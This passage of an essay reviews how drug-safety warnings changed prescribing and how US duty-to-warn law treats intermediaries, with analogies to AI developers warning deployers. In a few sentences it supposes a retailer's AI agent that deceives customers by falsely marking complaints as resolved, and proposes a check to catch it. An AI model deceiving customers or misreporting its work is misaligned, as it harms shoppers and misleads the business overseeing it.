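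An imperfect measure of suicide attempts can still show a real change if its errors stay constant. But if doctors or hospitals changed how they recorded poisonings, or if accidental overdoses rose, the figures would go up without any increase in suicide attempts. Spielmans and colleagues also find it illogical that fewer prescriptions would lead to more overdoses on psychotropic drugs. This objection is weaker, since psychotropic drugs include much more than antidepressants, and Fornaro and colleagues cite evidence that benzodiazepine (a class of sedative) use increased after the warning.

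Suicide deaths are a more objective measure, but they have many causes, including unemployment, alcohol, family trouble and access to firearms, and population studies typically control for few of these. In Swedish data from 1990 to 2000, higher antidepressant sales were associated with fewer suicides, but the association was no longer significant after adjustment for unemployment and alcohol sales. Among people up to 25, higher sales were associated with more suicides.

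Short time series are another source of error. An influential 2007 paper by Gibbons and colleagues linked the warnings to a 14% rise in US youth suicides between 2003 and 2004. FDA did not order the boxed warning until October 2004, so it can hardly explain a rise over that whole year, although the 2003 advisory might have contributed. Gibbons and colleagues predicted a further increase for 2005, which did not happen. Soumerai and colleagues intended their design criteria to reduce such biases.

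The critics also argue that the original risk is real. The evidence for it comes from randomised trials, which separate a drug's effects from other causes far better than any before-and-after comparison. In a publicly funded trial of 439 depressed adolescents, 9.2% of those on fluoxetine (Prozac) had suicidal events over 12 weeks, compared with 4.7% of those on fluoxetine plus cognitive behavioural therapy and 2.7% of those on placebo. Published reports may also have understated the problem. In one paroxetine trial, the original article listed five suicidal events on the drug, the FDA counted eight, and independent researchers who later reviewed the case records counted ten.

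Soumerai and colleagues concede that other events are the most likely threat to their conclusions. They considered the opioid epidemic, social media and the 2008 recession, and remained confident. Their main argument is that treatment fell suddenly, soon after the warnings, and that study after study found harms and no benefits. They want the FDA to move the boxed warning into the ordinary warnings or consider removing it altogether.

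The evidence that the warnings reduced treatment is fairly strong, because the timing argument works well for visits, diagnoses and prescriptions. The 2008 recession cannot explain a drop that began years earlier, and social media spread too gradually to cause an abrupt one. The timing argument is weaker for suicides, where the studies disagree and the deaths are few, so the claim that the warnings increased suicides is plausible but unproven. Both conclusions are compatible with the trial finding, because a drug can raise the risk of suicidal thoughts in some patients while a warning about it leaves others without treatment they need.

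### Why people may have avoided the drugs

The boxed warning was not the only influence. News outlets covered it heavily, and many reported that the drugs raised the risk of suicide, although the trials had recorded no suicides. The studies cannot separate the effect of the label from that of the news coverage. The wording may also have contributed. Fornaro and colleagues note that the risk looks small in absolute terms and much larger in relative terms. For example, "two more in 100" sounds milder than "double the risk".

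They also describe two Italian patients in their twenties who refused antidepressants after reading about the risk. One had read the package leaflet and material online, and the other was worried about the boxed warning. Both later attempted suicide, survived, and recovered after starting the medication. Their cases show how a warning can outweigh a psychiatrist's advice, since both patients stayed away even though their doctors offered reassurance or more frequent appointments. But two cases cannot show how often this happens, and both patients had other problems in their lives.

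A commentary on *Duty to Warn* stresses that the box was a reminder to monitor patients and that the FDA never intended to discourage appropriate prescribing. But a doctor who could not offer weekly appointments could more easily avoid blame by prescribing less.

### The UK decision of October 2026

On 15 October 2026 the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) made its own warnings more prominent. Patients and families had complained that the leaflets packed with antidepressants did not adequately communicate the risks of suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and of sexual dysfunction that continues after treatment stops. An expert group met between May 2024 and July 2025, heard from patients and bereaved or affected families, and considered research published since 2019. The review involved 28 antidepressants and 105 licence holders, according to health minister Ahmed's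 parliamentary answer, *Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors* (2025).

MHRA (2026) announced four changes:

- a boxed warning in the patient leaflet that directs readers to the information on suicidal thoughts and behaviour
- a patient card in or on the medicine box, with the main safety messages and advice on when and how to get help
- a separate safety leaflet on risks and benefits, due in 2027, for patients at their first appointment about antidepressants and for those already taking them
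- the term "post-SSRI sexual dysfunction" in the leaflets of certain antidepressants

Pharmacies may stock the card before it reaches the packs, Marshall (2026) reports in *Pharmacies could stock antidepressant suicidal behaviour warnings*.

The two reviews addressed different questions, though their recommendations look like opposites. The UK review examined whether patients knew about the risks, while the American review by Soumerai and colleagues examined what happened to treatment after a warning. The MHRA also tried to keep patients from avoiding treatment. It said the aim was "not to discourage use", that the benefits outweigh the risks for the vast majority of patients, and that nobody should stop taking the medicine without first speaking to a healthcare professional.

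The UK warning also comes with more manageable instructions. In *Antidepressants* (2026), the MHRA asks clinicians to discuss the risk when they start a drug, change its dose or next review the patient. It advises patients with new or worsening suicidal thoughts to seek urgent help, and lists telephone and text services they can contact. Doctors still have to monitor patients regularly, which takes appointments, but most of the other steps fit into existing consultations. It is too early to know whether this approach will keep people in treatment.

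### A deployer's equivalent

The US experience suggests that warning of a danger without offering a workable response can lead people to avoid the product. The FDA did attach an action to its warning, but few practices could carry it out. The evidence is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it. All these US studies concern the same set of warnings, so they cannot show what would have happened with a more realistic schedule or calmer headlines.

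Applying this lesson to AI is an inference. Suppose a developer tells the furniture retailer that its model "may deceive customers" and should be "closely supervised". At five minutes per transcript, reading a million conversations a year would take about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 people working full-time, so the retailer will probably ignore the advice or drop the model. A workable instruction would be to run a daily check that flags every complaint marked as resolved for which the order system has no record of a refund, replacement or referral to staff. An engineer could write that check in a day or so, and a person would only need to read the flagged cases.

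Avoiding a model is often less harmful than avoiding an antidepressant. Untreated depression is dangerous, whereas a retailer without an AI agent can go back to human staff, and sometimes it should. The greater danger is that the retailer switches to a competing model whose developer has disclosed nothing, and wrongly assumes that model is safer. FDA's boxed warning covered all antidepressants, so no manufacturer could gain customers by not disclosing the risk. A developer that is the only one to publish a warning can lose customers to competitors that don't. It can reduce the problem by saying whether it expects similar models to behave the same way, and by reporting how often the behaviour still occurs once the recommended check is in place.

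## Why some drug warnings change practice and others do not

The anaemia drugs epoetin and darbepoetin make it possible to compare how two groups of doctors responded to the same warning, which the antidepressant studies could not do. In March 2007 the FDA put a boxed warning on both drugs. Cancer doctors sharply reduced their use of them, while prescribing at dialysis centres changed much less.

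Both drugs stimulate the body to make red blood cells, so patients need fewer transfusions. By 2007, trials had found more blood clots and earlier deaths among cancer patients on the drugs. They had also found more deaths, heart attacks and strokes among kidney patients whose doctors aimed for high red-cell levels.

FDA gave the two groups of doctors different instructions. It limited use in cancer to chemotherapy patients whose treatment was palliative, meaning not intended to cure, according to Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents*. Kidney doctors could go on treating all their patients, but at the lowest dose that would avoid transfusions. They also had to keep haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red cells, from exceeding 12 grams per decilitre. Thamer, Zhang and colleagues (2024) quote these instructions in *Do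 Safety Warnings Change Prescribing among the US Dialysis Population?*

### The fall among cancer patients

John Bian and colleagues ran the cancer study with the best control group. Among 45,319 patients aged 66 and over on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, between 2004 and 2009, they compared those with breast, colorectal or lung cancer, whom the warning targeted, with those who had myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of bone marrow cancers that it did not cover. The two groups used the drugs at similar rates before the warning. Healio's *FDA boxed warning reduces erythropoietin-stimulating agent use* (2017) reports that afterwards the likelihood of use among the targeted patients fell by 20.2 percentage points relative to the others, but hospital admissions for blood clots did not change significantly.

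At the end of July 2007, less than five months after the boxed warning, Medicare restricted payment for the drugs in most cancers. Doctors had to document anaemia, show that the drug was working, and stop within eight weeks of the last chemotherapy (Hendrick, Davidoff and colleagues, 2014, *Effect of Erythropoiesis-Stimulating Agent Policy Decisions on Off-Label Use in Myelodysplastic Syndromes*). Medicare did not apply the limit to myelodysplastic syndromes. As a result, neither the warning nor the payment limit applied to Bian's comparison group, and the study cannot separate their effects.

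The comparison group may have been affected too. Hendrick and colleagues found that doctors became less likely to give the drugs to patients newly diagnosed with myelodysplastic syndromes after mid-2007, even when the analysis excluded patients who started on newer treatments. If the boxed warning or the payment limit caused some of that decline, the 20-point figure understates their combined effect.

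Doctors in the US veterans' health system are salaried and earn nothing extra for giving injections. Hoque and colleagues found that epoetin use among the system's chemotherapy patients with anaemia fell from 22% in 2005 to 1% in 2012, and darbepoetin use fell from 11% to 1%. Use was already declining before the boxed warning in 2007, after two trials published in 2003 raised concerns, so much of the fall was not due to the warning. The warning coincided with additional immediate drops of 4.3 percentage points for epoetin and 3.1 for darbepoetin. Blood clots and deaths did not decrease here either.

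### The mixed response in dialysis

*Influence of safety warnings on ESA prescribing among dialysis patients* (Thamer, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) examined epoetin doses for more than 200,000 Medicare patients a month, from 30 months before the boxed warning to 30 months after it. The average dose fell by 7%, from 19,486 to 18,191 units a week. But the researchers found no significant shift in doses in March 2007, when the warning was issued, so they could not attribute the fall to it.

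The average hides large differences between patients and between dialysis centres. Haematocrit, in the table below, is the percentage of blood volume made up of red cells. A haematocrit of 36% corresponds roughly to the haemoglobin limit of 12 in the box.

| Group | Immediate change in weekly dose (units) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | −882 | 0.26 |
| Haematocrit 36% or higher | −4,744 | below 0.0001 |
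| Haematocrit below 30% | +6,220 | 0.013 |
| Non-profit centres | −2,487 | 0.015 |
| For-profit centres | No significant change | 0.44 |

Doctors cut doses for the patients above the limit, and the share of patients above it fell from 51% to 41%. So the warning may have worked where it gave doctors a number to check. Thamer and colleagues suggest that two worrying trials that had appeared four months earlier may also explain the change. Doctors may have felt justified in keeping doses high for the most anaemic patients because the boxed warning emphasised avoiding transfusions.

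The difference between non-profit and for-profit centres is less certain. The researchers tested many subgroups without correcting for the number of tests, so the p-value of 0.015 is weaker evidence than it would be from a single test. Individual chains also did not follow the pattern. One of the two largest for-profit chains cut its doses by 2,148 units and the other made no change, while the largest non-profit chain raised its doses from a low starting point.

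### Consent forms, payment and alternatives

A signed patient acknowledgement cannot explain the fall in ESA use among cancer patients, because FDA introduced it only in 2010. The programme required prescribers to be certified, and doctor and patient to sign a form before each new course of treatment. It covered cancer patients but not kidney patients. According to FDA's *Information on Erythropoiesis-Stimulating Agents (ESA)*, full implementation in 2011 had "minimal impact" beyond the changes that followed earlier FDA actions and the Medicare limit. FDA ended the programme in 2017. The form may still have affected when doctors started treatment, since Hoque and colleagues found that veterans' average haematocrit at the first dose fell from 30% to 21% after 2010.

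Payment is a better explanation. Medicare's limit on payment for the drug in cancer care reinforced the warning, while its payment rules for dialysis worked against it. Dialysis centres earned more when they gave more epoetin, and the drug produced about a quarter of their profits, according to Thamer and colleagues. In January 2011 Medicare switched to a fixed payment per treatment that included the drug, so each dose became a cost to the centre.

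Dialysis centres began cutting doses before the fixed payment took effect. The US Government Accountability Office found that use in dialysis was generally stable from 2007 until Medicare proposed the new system in mid-2009 (Pink Sheet, 2012). Use then declined gradually, and much faster after Medicare issued the final rule in the third quarter of 2010. The decline was well under way when FDA recommended more conservative dosing in June 2011.

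International data support the same conclusion. A study cited in *Payment systems for dialysis and their effects* found substantial declines in the United States between 2010 and 2013 but not in the other countries it followed. *Comparative changes in treatment practices and clinical outcomes* (Monda, Joseph and colleagues, 2015) compared small dialysis organisations' centres that adopted the fixed payment at once with others that phased it in over four years. After adjustment, patients at the centres that switched at once received about 42,000 units a month, compared with 55,000 at the others. However, the centres chose whether to phase in the payment, and those that switched at once already used lower doses. Several of the researchers worked for Amgen, which makes epoetin.

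The lack of a good alternative may have made dialysis doctors more reluctant to cut doses. Both groups of patients can have transfusions, and several studies found that these became more common among cancer patients after Medicare's limit. But dialysis patients may need treatment for anaemia for years, whereas chemotherapy ends. Still, this cannot be the main explanation. *Trends in anemia management in US hemodialysis patients 2004–2010* reports that doses for patients in their first 18 months of dialysis fell by 30–36% in 2010, although transfusion was no better an alternative than before.

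A deployer can face a similar conflict of interest. If the furniture retailer's agent falsely marks complaints as resolved, the retailer saves on refunds and staff time, at least until shoppers complain elsewhere. To act on the developer's warning, the retailer would have to give up those savings.

### How to read an interrupted time series

Most of the studies of drug warnings use an interrupted time series. Researchers fit one straight line to an outcome before a dated event and another line after it. In its simplest form, the model is:

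outcome = a + b × t + c × after + d × after × (t − T)

Here t is the month, T is the month of the event, and "after" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The coefficient a is the starting level, b is the slope before the event, c is the immediate jump, and d is the change in slope. The estimated effect at any later date is the gap between the line fitted after the event and an extension of the line fitted before it.

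*Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* (Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2026) shows why it matters to read an immediate jump in a drug's use separately from a change in its slope over time. In March 2020, the FDA announced a boxed warning for montelukast, a common asthma pill, about possible psychiatric effects, including suicidal thoughts. The study used insurance claims from October 2017 to December 2022, covering roughly 600,000 to 750,000 asthma patients a month.

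| | New users per 1,000 non-users a month | All users per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 5.8 | 160.0 |
| Slope before the warning | Not significant | +0.2 a month, not significant |
| Immediate jump | −1.7 | +3.3, not significant |
| Change in slope | Not significant | −0.9 a month |

New use dropped by nearly 30% and stayed down. Total use barely changed at first, because people already taking the drug could keep renewing their prescriptions. With fewer people starting the drug, total use declined gradually, which appears as a change in slope. By December 2022 it was 151.7 per 1,000, about 5% below the starting level.

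That 5% depends on the assumption that use would otherwise have stayed flat. If the earlier slope of 0.2 a month had continued, use would have reached about 172 per 1,000, and the shortfall would be about 12%. The data do not show which forecast is better, because the earlier slope was too small to distinguish from zero.

The pandemic is a more serious problem because it reached the United States in the same month as the montelukast warning. Patients who miss appointments are less likely to start new drugs, so montelukast use could have fallen even without the warning. Shanmugam and colleagues therefore compared montelukast with other asthma drugs that patients do not inhale, such as theophylline and several antibody treatments. Use of those drugs grew slightly faster after March 2020, while montelukast use declined.

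This makes the pandemic a less likely explanation, but the comparison drugs are a poor match. Fewer than 2% of the patients took them, and the antibody treatments were already gaining users. The comparison also covers total use, whereas missed appointments would mainly affect new use. Stronger evidence is that new use was still low two years later, when a temporary interruption in care should have ended.

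The trend in prescribing also matters when a drug is gaining popularity. In September 2015, European regulators sent doctors a letter about severe high blood pressure in patients taking mirabegron, a drug for overactive bladder. Moriarty, Razzaque and colleagues (2018), in *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England*, studied 7,408 practices. Mirabegron's share of prescriptions for the condition was growing by 0.294 percentage points a month before the letter, and that growth slowed by 0.036 points afterward. Because growth only slowed, a simple before-and-after average would have shown use rising. There was no immediate jump overall, and about as many practices had a significant immediate increase (1.9%) as a decrease (1.8%).

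A control group helps show what would have happened without the warning, which even a well-fitted time series cannot show on its own. Bian told The Hospitalist that the evidence on boxed warnings remained inconclusive largely because almost all of it came from before-and-after studies with no control group.

### Two antipsychotic warnings in Scotland

UK regulators warned in 2004 and again in 2009 about giving antipsychotics to older people with dementia. Doctors often used these drugs to control agitation and other behavioural symptoms, although the drugs had limited benefits and increased the risk of stroke and death. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* (Guthrie, Clark and colleagues, 2013) followed prescribing at 87 Scottish practices from 2001 to 2011.

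| | March 2004 | March 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Letter to all healthcare professionals, marked urgent | Bulletin with limited circulation |
| Drugs | Mainly risperidone and olanzapine | All antipsychotics |
| Advice | Do not use these drugs for behavioural symptoms; review current patients | Weigh risks and benefits; consider stroke risk before prescribing |
| Immediate change in share of patients on an antipsychotic | −5.9 percentage points | None |
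| Slope per quarter, before and after | +0.61, then +0.07 points | +0.07, then −0.44 points |

Prescribing changed in line with the advice in each warning. The 2004 letter told doctors to review patients already on the drugs, and more patients stopped taking them. The 2009 bulletin had no such instruction. Fewer patients started an antipsychotic after it, but the rate of stopping did not change.

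The bulletin may still have had a considerable effect. The share of patients on an antipsychotic fell from 18.4% to 13.5% over the next two years, almost as much as the immediate drop in 2004. But other guidance on dementia appeared around the same time, so the bulletin may explain only part of the fall.

The 2004 and 2009 warnings differed in both wording and delivery, so the study cannot show whether the clear instructions or the urgent letter was responsible for the 2004 warning's effect. By 2009, doctors had also known about the stroke risk for five years. After the 2004 letter, some patients moved to other antipsychotics, at first mostly haloperidol, whose risks regulators had not yet established.

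### Cisapride: a clear warning with little effect

Cisapride, a heartburn drug, could cause fatal heart rhythms in patients who had certain diseases or took certain other medicines. In June 1998 the FDA added to the drug's boxed warning, naming the patients who should not take it, and the manufacturer wrote to doctors. Smalley, Shatin and colleagues (2000) checked the records of 24,840 users in the year before the change and 22,459 in the year after in *Contraindicated use of cisapride*.

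The share of users with a contraindication fell from 26% to 24% in one managed care organisation and from 30% to 28% in another. It fell from 60% to 58% in a state Medicaid programme, which provides public insurance for people on low incomes. The improvement was not much larger among new users. The FDA had given a specific instruction and doctors had received it by letter, so these two features are not enough to change practice.

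*Drug Utilization of Cisapride and Contraindicated Drugs*, a conference abstract from the same year (2000), reports a larger effect. Overlapping prescriptions for cisapride and a contraindicated medicine fell by 15% after a warning in October 1995 and by a further 30% after another in June 1998. The abstract counts only drug combinations, while Smalley and colleagues also counted diseases. It also gives relative reductions, but a fall from 26% to 24% is still only about 8% in relative terms, so the different measures do not fully explain the gap between the two results.

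The response may have been weak because the warning was hard to apply. A doctor had to check each patient against a list of diseases and medicines, which included the common antibiotic erythromycin, according to AHRQ's *Inappropriate prescribing of a popular heartburn drug continues despite FDA regulatory action*. Another doctor might later prescribe the antibiotic without knowing the patient was taking cisapride. None of this research tested that explanation. In March 2000, Janssen, the manufacturer, announced that it would stop marketing the drug in the United States that July. By then there had been 341 reports of abnormal heart rhythms, 80 of them fatal, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *Janssen to Stop Marketing Cisapride* (2000).

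### Varenicline: an institution adds its own rules

In November 2007, the FDA warned of suicidal thoughts and erratic behaviour in patients taking varenicline, a stop-smoking drug. It issued a public health advisory in February 2008 and added a boxed warning in July 2009. The veterans' health system repeated the warnings to its own doctors and also changed its prescribing criteria, so that doctors had to assess a patient's suicide risk before starting the drug and keep assessing it during treatment.

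Desai, Good and colleagues (2019) compared varenicline use in the veterans' health system and in Medicaid in *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use*. In the year after the 2008 advisory, the number of veterans on the drug fell by 68.7%, from 32,581 to 10,182 a quarter, while Medicaid prescriptions fell by 38.0%. The number of veterans taking it fell by a further 18.5% in the 12 months after the boxed warning, so most of the decline came before that warning.

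Desai and colleagues think the additional rules and warnings probably explain the larger fall among veterans. But the veterans' system was also under unusual pressure. The *Washington Times* had run critical reports about a trial that gave varenicline to veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder, and a congressional committee held a hearing about it in 2008. The study cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the publicity.

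In June 2016 a large randomised trial found that the drug did not significantly increase psychiatric effects compared with a nicotine patch or placebo, and FDA removed the drug's boxed warning that December. Use among veterans recovered slowly and was still 42% below its early-2008 peak at the end of 2018. Medicaid prescriptions had passed their earlier peak by then, though Medicaid enrolment had also grown.

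The warning may have led to deaths. Desai and colleagues estimate that about 20,500 more veterans would have quit smoking if varenicline use had stayed at its 2008 level, and that these missed chances to quit could lead to 454 deaths. They acknowledge that the estimate may seem speculative because it combines quit rates and death rates from other populations. Nicotine replacement use rose by 32.1% in the year after the advisory, but varenicline is more effective.

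A deployer can make a developer's warning more effective by adding its own restrictions, but these may stay in place after the evidence no longer supports them. If the retailer responds to a warning by barring its agent from issuing refunds, it should record which finding and model version prompted the rule, so that someone knows when to reconsider it.

### Features that go with an effect

A review of 49 studies, published in 2012, helps to show whether these cases are typical. Dusetzina (2011) presented its results in *Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors*. The studies covered 16 drugs or drug classes in the United States, and a third of them concerned antidepressants. The response depended partly on what FDA had asked for:

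- **More monitoring:** no large or lasting increase.
- **Avoiding a combination of drugs:** gradual change, with significant declines in most cases after more than a year or repeated warnings.
- **Avoiding use in one group of patients:** declines in that group, but also in groups outside the warning.
- **General caution:** widely varying responses.

The result for drug combinations may help explain the cisapride result, because Smalley and colleagues followed patients for only one year after the 1998 warning. Dusetzina also found that doctors and patients were largely unaware of the FDA's specific recommendations. Dusetzina's review could not account for what doctors already knew or for changes in drug marketing.

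The table lists these results alongside the individual cases. Trials of label layout randomly assign readers to different layouts, but none of these studies randomly assigned doctors to different warnings, so even the better comparisons cannot rule out other explanations.

| Feature | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Following the warning does not cost the recipient money | Dialysis doses before and after the payment change; US and foreign trends; centres on different payment terms | Comparison, the strongest here |
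| The decision is whether to start, not whether to stop | New and existing montelukast users; the same pattern across the review | Comparison, with cisapride as an exception |
| The institution adds its own rules | Veterans' system and Medicaid | Comparison, but publicity also differed |
| The warning names a specific action | Two Scottish warnings; dialysis patients above the haemoglobin limit; the review | Comparison, but other things changed too |
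| The warning goes directly to the person who decides | Scottish letter and bulletin | Mostly conjecture, since the cisapride letter had little effect |
| A good alternative exists | Faster declines across the review; no alternative recommended in the mirabegron letter | Mostly conjecture about the cause |
| The warning is repeated | Larger responses across the review | Mostly conjecture, since evidence and publicity also accumulate |
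| The patient signs a form | Little change in overall use of the anaemia drugs | Little support |

For AI developers, the difference between starting and stopping a drug may be the most useful of these results. A business choosing a model can read a warning before it has built anything, while a retailer with a working agent has already connected its refund system and trained its staff. A warning in a system card may therefore influence new customers but not existing ones. The 2004 Scottish letter suggests writing to existing customers separately and asking them to review the agents they already run.

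## When warning an intermediary satisfies the duty to warn

The 1998 letter about cisapride barely changed what doctors prescribed, but a warning with little effect can still legally protect the company that gave it. A US manufacturer must normally warn the person who uses its product, but two doctrines allow it to warn someone else instead. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug maker that adequately warns the prescriber does not have to warn the patient. Under the sophisticated intermediary doctrine, a supplier of materials or parts may, under certain conditions, rely on a knowledgeable buyer to warn people further along the supply chain. An AI developer that reports hazardous behaviour to its deployers but not to their users would need a court to accept a similar doctrine.

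### What the injured person must prove

State law governs these claims, and the details vary. Two decisions by California's highest court set out the elements: the Supreme Court of California's *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc* (2016), on asbestos, and Justice Groban's *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2024), on electroconvulsive therapy (ECT). In outline, the plaintiff must prove four things:

1. The defendant belongs to the product's chain of distribution. Everyone in that chain has a duty to warn, including suppliers of raw materials.
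2. The defendant knew of the risk, or could have known of it from the best scientific knowledge at the time.
3. The defendant gave no adequate warning. Drug makers do not have to warn of speculative or negligible risks, or of risks that doctors already know about.
4. The lack of a warning was a substantial factor in causing an injury. In a drug case, this means that the drug can cause such an injury, that it did so in this patient, and that the patient took it because the warning was missing.

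A plaintiff can sue under negligence, strict liability, or both. Negligence requires proof that a reasonably careful company would have given the warning. Under strict liability, the company's reasons for not warning don't matter.

An AI developer's test report could settle the second element, because it records what the developer knew and when. A developer can't avoid the duty by not testing, because the duty also covers risks it could have known about. But a plaintiff would struggle to prove that a developer could have known about a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 conversations.

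Product liability generally covers physical injury and damage to other property. A shopper who loses only a refund would have to rely on contract or consumer protection law.

### From an eye injury to section 6(d)

The phrase "learned intermediary" comes from Sterling Drug v. Cornish, a 1966 federal appeals court decision. Go Syfert's *Sterling Drug, Inc., a Corp. v. Maxine F. Cornish* reproduces the opinion. Cornish took Aralen, an arthritis drug, every day from November 1958 to December 1962, and it permanently damaged her eyesight. The first medical article on this side effect came out in October 1959. Sterling added the risk to its "product card" in 1960, and its sales representatives gave the new card to doctors. The company did not write to all doctors until January 1963, a month after Cornish had stopped taking the drug. The appeals court upheld an $80,000 judgment in her favor.

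Sterling had argued that it owed no warning to the few people who were unusually sensitive to the drug. Earlier cases supported this for goods sold over the counter, because sensitive buyers usually do not know they are sensitive, so a label cannot help them. The court answered that prescription drugs are different because a doctor stands between the maker and the patient. A doctor who knows the early symptoms can often prevent the injury, particularly if it develops slowly. The doctor's role was therefore originally a reason to require a warning from the company, though later courts used it to explain why the company had to warn only the doctor.

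The product card is the part of the case closest to AI practice. The jury could have found that doctors did not regularly consult the cards and might not notice a change in one. A developer that adds a finding to a published system card without telling existing customers runs the same risk that the change will go unnoticed. Sterling also blamed Cornish's doctors for not keeping up with the medical literature. The court found this irrelevant because, if the company had not made reasonable efforts to warn the doctors, it was liable whatever they did.

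The modern version of the doctrine is in section 6(d) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts on product liability, published in 1998. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, writes Restatements to summarize US case law. They do not bind courts, but courts often adopt them. Under section 6(d), a drug maker must give reasonable warnings to the health-care providers who can reduce the risk. It must warn the patient directly if it knows, or has reason to know, that those providers will not be able to reduce the risk.

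Courts give three main reasons for the doctrine:

- **Expertise.** As Groban explains, patients cannot evaluate highly technical information, and a warning straight from the manufacturer might frighten them away from treatment they need. The dispute over antidepressant warnings makes this fear look reasonable.
- **Individual judgement.** The doctor weighs the drug's risks against the needs and medical history of a particular patient.
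- **Direct contact.** The doctor talks to the patient and has a separate legal duty to disclose material risks. A patient whose doctor received a proper warning and kept quiet can sue the doctor, but not the manufacturer.

### Mass clinics, advertising and West Virginia

The doctrine does not apply when nobody exercises individual judgement. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc* (1968), a man contracted polio after taking Wyeth's oral vaccine at a mass immunisation clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. The court set aside a judgment for Wyeth. No doctor had considered whether the vaccine suited each person, so Wyeth had to make sure that warnings reached the recipients, either by warning them itself or by requiring the purchaser to do so.

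In 1974, another appeals court reached a similar result in Reyes v. Wyeth. A nurse at a public clinic in Texas had given the vaccine to a baby, who then developed polio. The nurse had read the warning in the package but did not pass it on to the mother. The court held Wyeth liable because it should have foreseen that clinics would give the vaccine without a doctor assessing each patient.

New Jersey's highest court added a second exception in Perez v. Wyeth (1999). Wyeth had advertised Norplant, a contraceptive implant, directly to women on television and in magazines. The court reasoned that a company that markets a drug to patients cannot also claim that only doctors need its warnings. But it presumed that a company had met its duty to consumers if it complied with the FDA's requirements. Few other states have adopted the exception.

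In State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson v. Karl (2007), a narrow majority of West Virginia's highest court went further and refused to adopt the doctrine at all, partly because drug advertising had changed how patients and doctors make decisions. The case arose from the death of a woman on her third day of taking the heartburn drug cisapride. In 2016 the legislature reversed the court's position with a statute that protects manufacturers who adequately warn a learned intermediary.

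### If the doctor would have prescribed it anyway

Even if a warning was inadequate, the patient has to prove that it caused the injury. Michelle Himes had severe depression that at least nine drugs had failed to relieve. Her doctor gave her electroconvulsive therapy 26 times, and she says it left her with permanent brain damage and memory loss. Somatics, which made the device, argued that even if its warning was inadequate, Himes should lose because her doctor would still have recommended the treatment after a stronger one.

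The California court disagreed. A patient can prove causation by showing that the doctor would have passed on the stronger warning and that an objectively prudent person in the patient's position would then have refused the treatment. The patient's own testimony cannot settle this, because anyone who has been injured is likely to believe afterwards that they would have refused. The patient's case is weaker if the doctor would still have recommended the treatment or if there were no alternatives. Groban accepted that a prudent person would rarely refuse a last-resort treatment that the doctor thought necessary to save their life.

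The decision left the duty itself unchanged. Boranian, who writes for a defence-side blog on drug litigation, complains that plaintiffs are already stretching it "beyond bounds".

By analogy, an AI developer could still be liable even if the deployer says it would have launched its product despite a warning. An injured user could argue that the deployer would have displayed the warning and that a prudent user would then not have used the product. However, the court confined its objective test to prescription drugs and medical devices, so the test does not directly apply to AI.

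The court also left open what happens if the doctor would never have read the warning. Somatics argued that Himes's doctor had read none of its materials, which broke the causal chain. The Sterling court would have asked whether the company made reasonable efforts to get the doctor's attention. This issue matters for AI because many deployers will not read a long system card.

### Why FDA approval did not protect Wyeth

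A regulator's approval of a warning does not necessarily make it adequate in court. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, went to a clinic with a migraine and received Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan by IV push, a direct injection into a vein. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The FDA-approved label warned about gangrene but did not tell clinicians to use an IV drip, which is safer.

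In Wyeth v. Levine (2009), the drug maker Wyeth argued that federal approval of its label overrode Vermont's law on warnings. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. The rule that lets drug makers add new warnings quickly would have allowed Wyeth to strengthen the warning first and get the FDA's approval afterwards. A manufacturer is responsible for its label at all times, but the defense based on federal approval can succeed if there is clear evidence that the FDA would have refused the change.

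An AI developer that follows a government template for disclosures could face the same problem. Unless a statute said otherwise, the completed template would probably be evidence of care but would not guarantee protection from liability, especially if the developer later learned something new and was free to add it.

### Suppliers of materials and parts

AI developers usually supply other businesses, so the law on industrial suppliers may fit them better than the law on drugs. Section 388 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from 1965, covers suppliers of dangerous goods. Under comment n, warning the buyer is enough only if it gives reasonable assurance that the information will reach the people whose safety depends on it. Courts must weigh the seriousness and likelihood of the harm against the burden of warning those people directly.

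In Persons v. Salomon, a 1990 California case, a company knew that its ski bindings might not release properly with certain untreated boots. It warned a rental shop and taught the staff how to recognise and treat those boots, but did not warn individual skiers. A skier fell and the bindings failed to release. The company still won the case because it had no effective way to reach the skiers, and the shop had its own legal duty to protect them.

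*Webb* is the harder case. In the 1970s, Special Electric brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, the country's largest maker of asbestos products. William Webb, a warehouseman and driver, handled Johns-Manville's dusty, unlabelled pipes and learned in 2011 that he had mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. The jury assigned 49% of the fault to Johns-Manville, 18% to Special Electric and 33% to others. Special Electric had argued that it had no duty to warn such an expert buyer, and the trial judge overturned the verdict against it.

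The Supreme Court of California sided with Webb and formally adopted the sophisticated intermediary doctrine. To use it, a supplier must prove two things:

1. It adequately warned the buyer, or it knew that the buyer was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger.
2. It actually relied on the buyer to warn others, and this was reasonable.

Special Electric's evidence was weak on both points. Johns-Manville had known since the 1930s that asbestos was dangerous, but the evidence did not establish that it knew about the especially high risk from crocidolite. At least one Special Electric salesman had told customers that crocidolite was safer. Special Electric also offered no evidence that it had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. A former employee testified that Johns-Manville had not warned its own workers before the mid-1970s, so the jury could have found any reliance unreasonable.

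Whether a supplier can reasonably rely on a buyer to pass on a warning depends on how serious the risk is, how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on, and how feasible it is to warn end users directly. Reliance is more reasonable if the buyer has its own legal duty to warn and less reasonable if the buyer fears losing sales. If the danger is extreme, the supplier may have to ask how the buyer warns its customers, and it cannot ignore known signs that the warning will not reach them.

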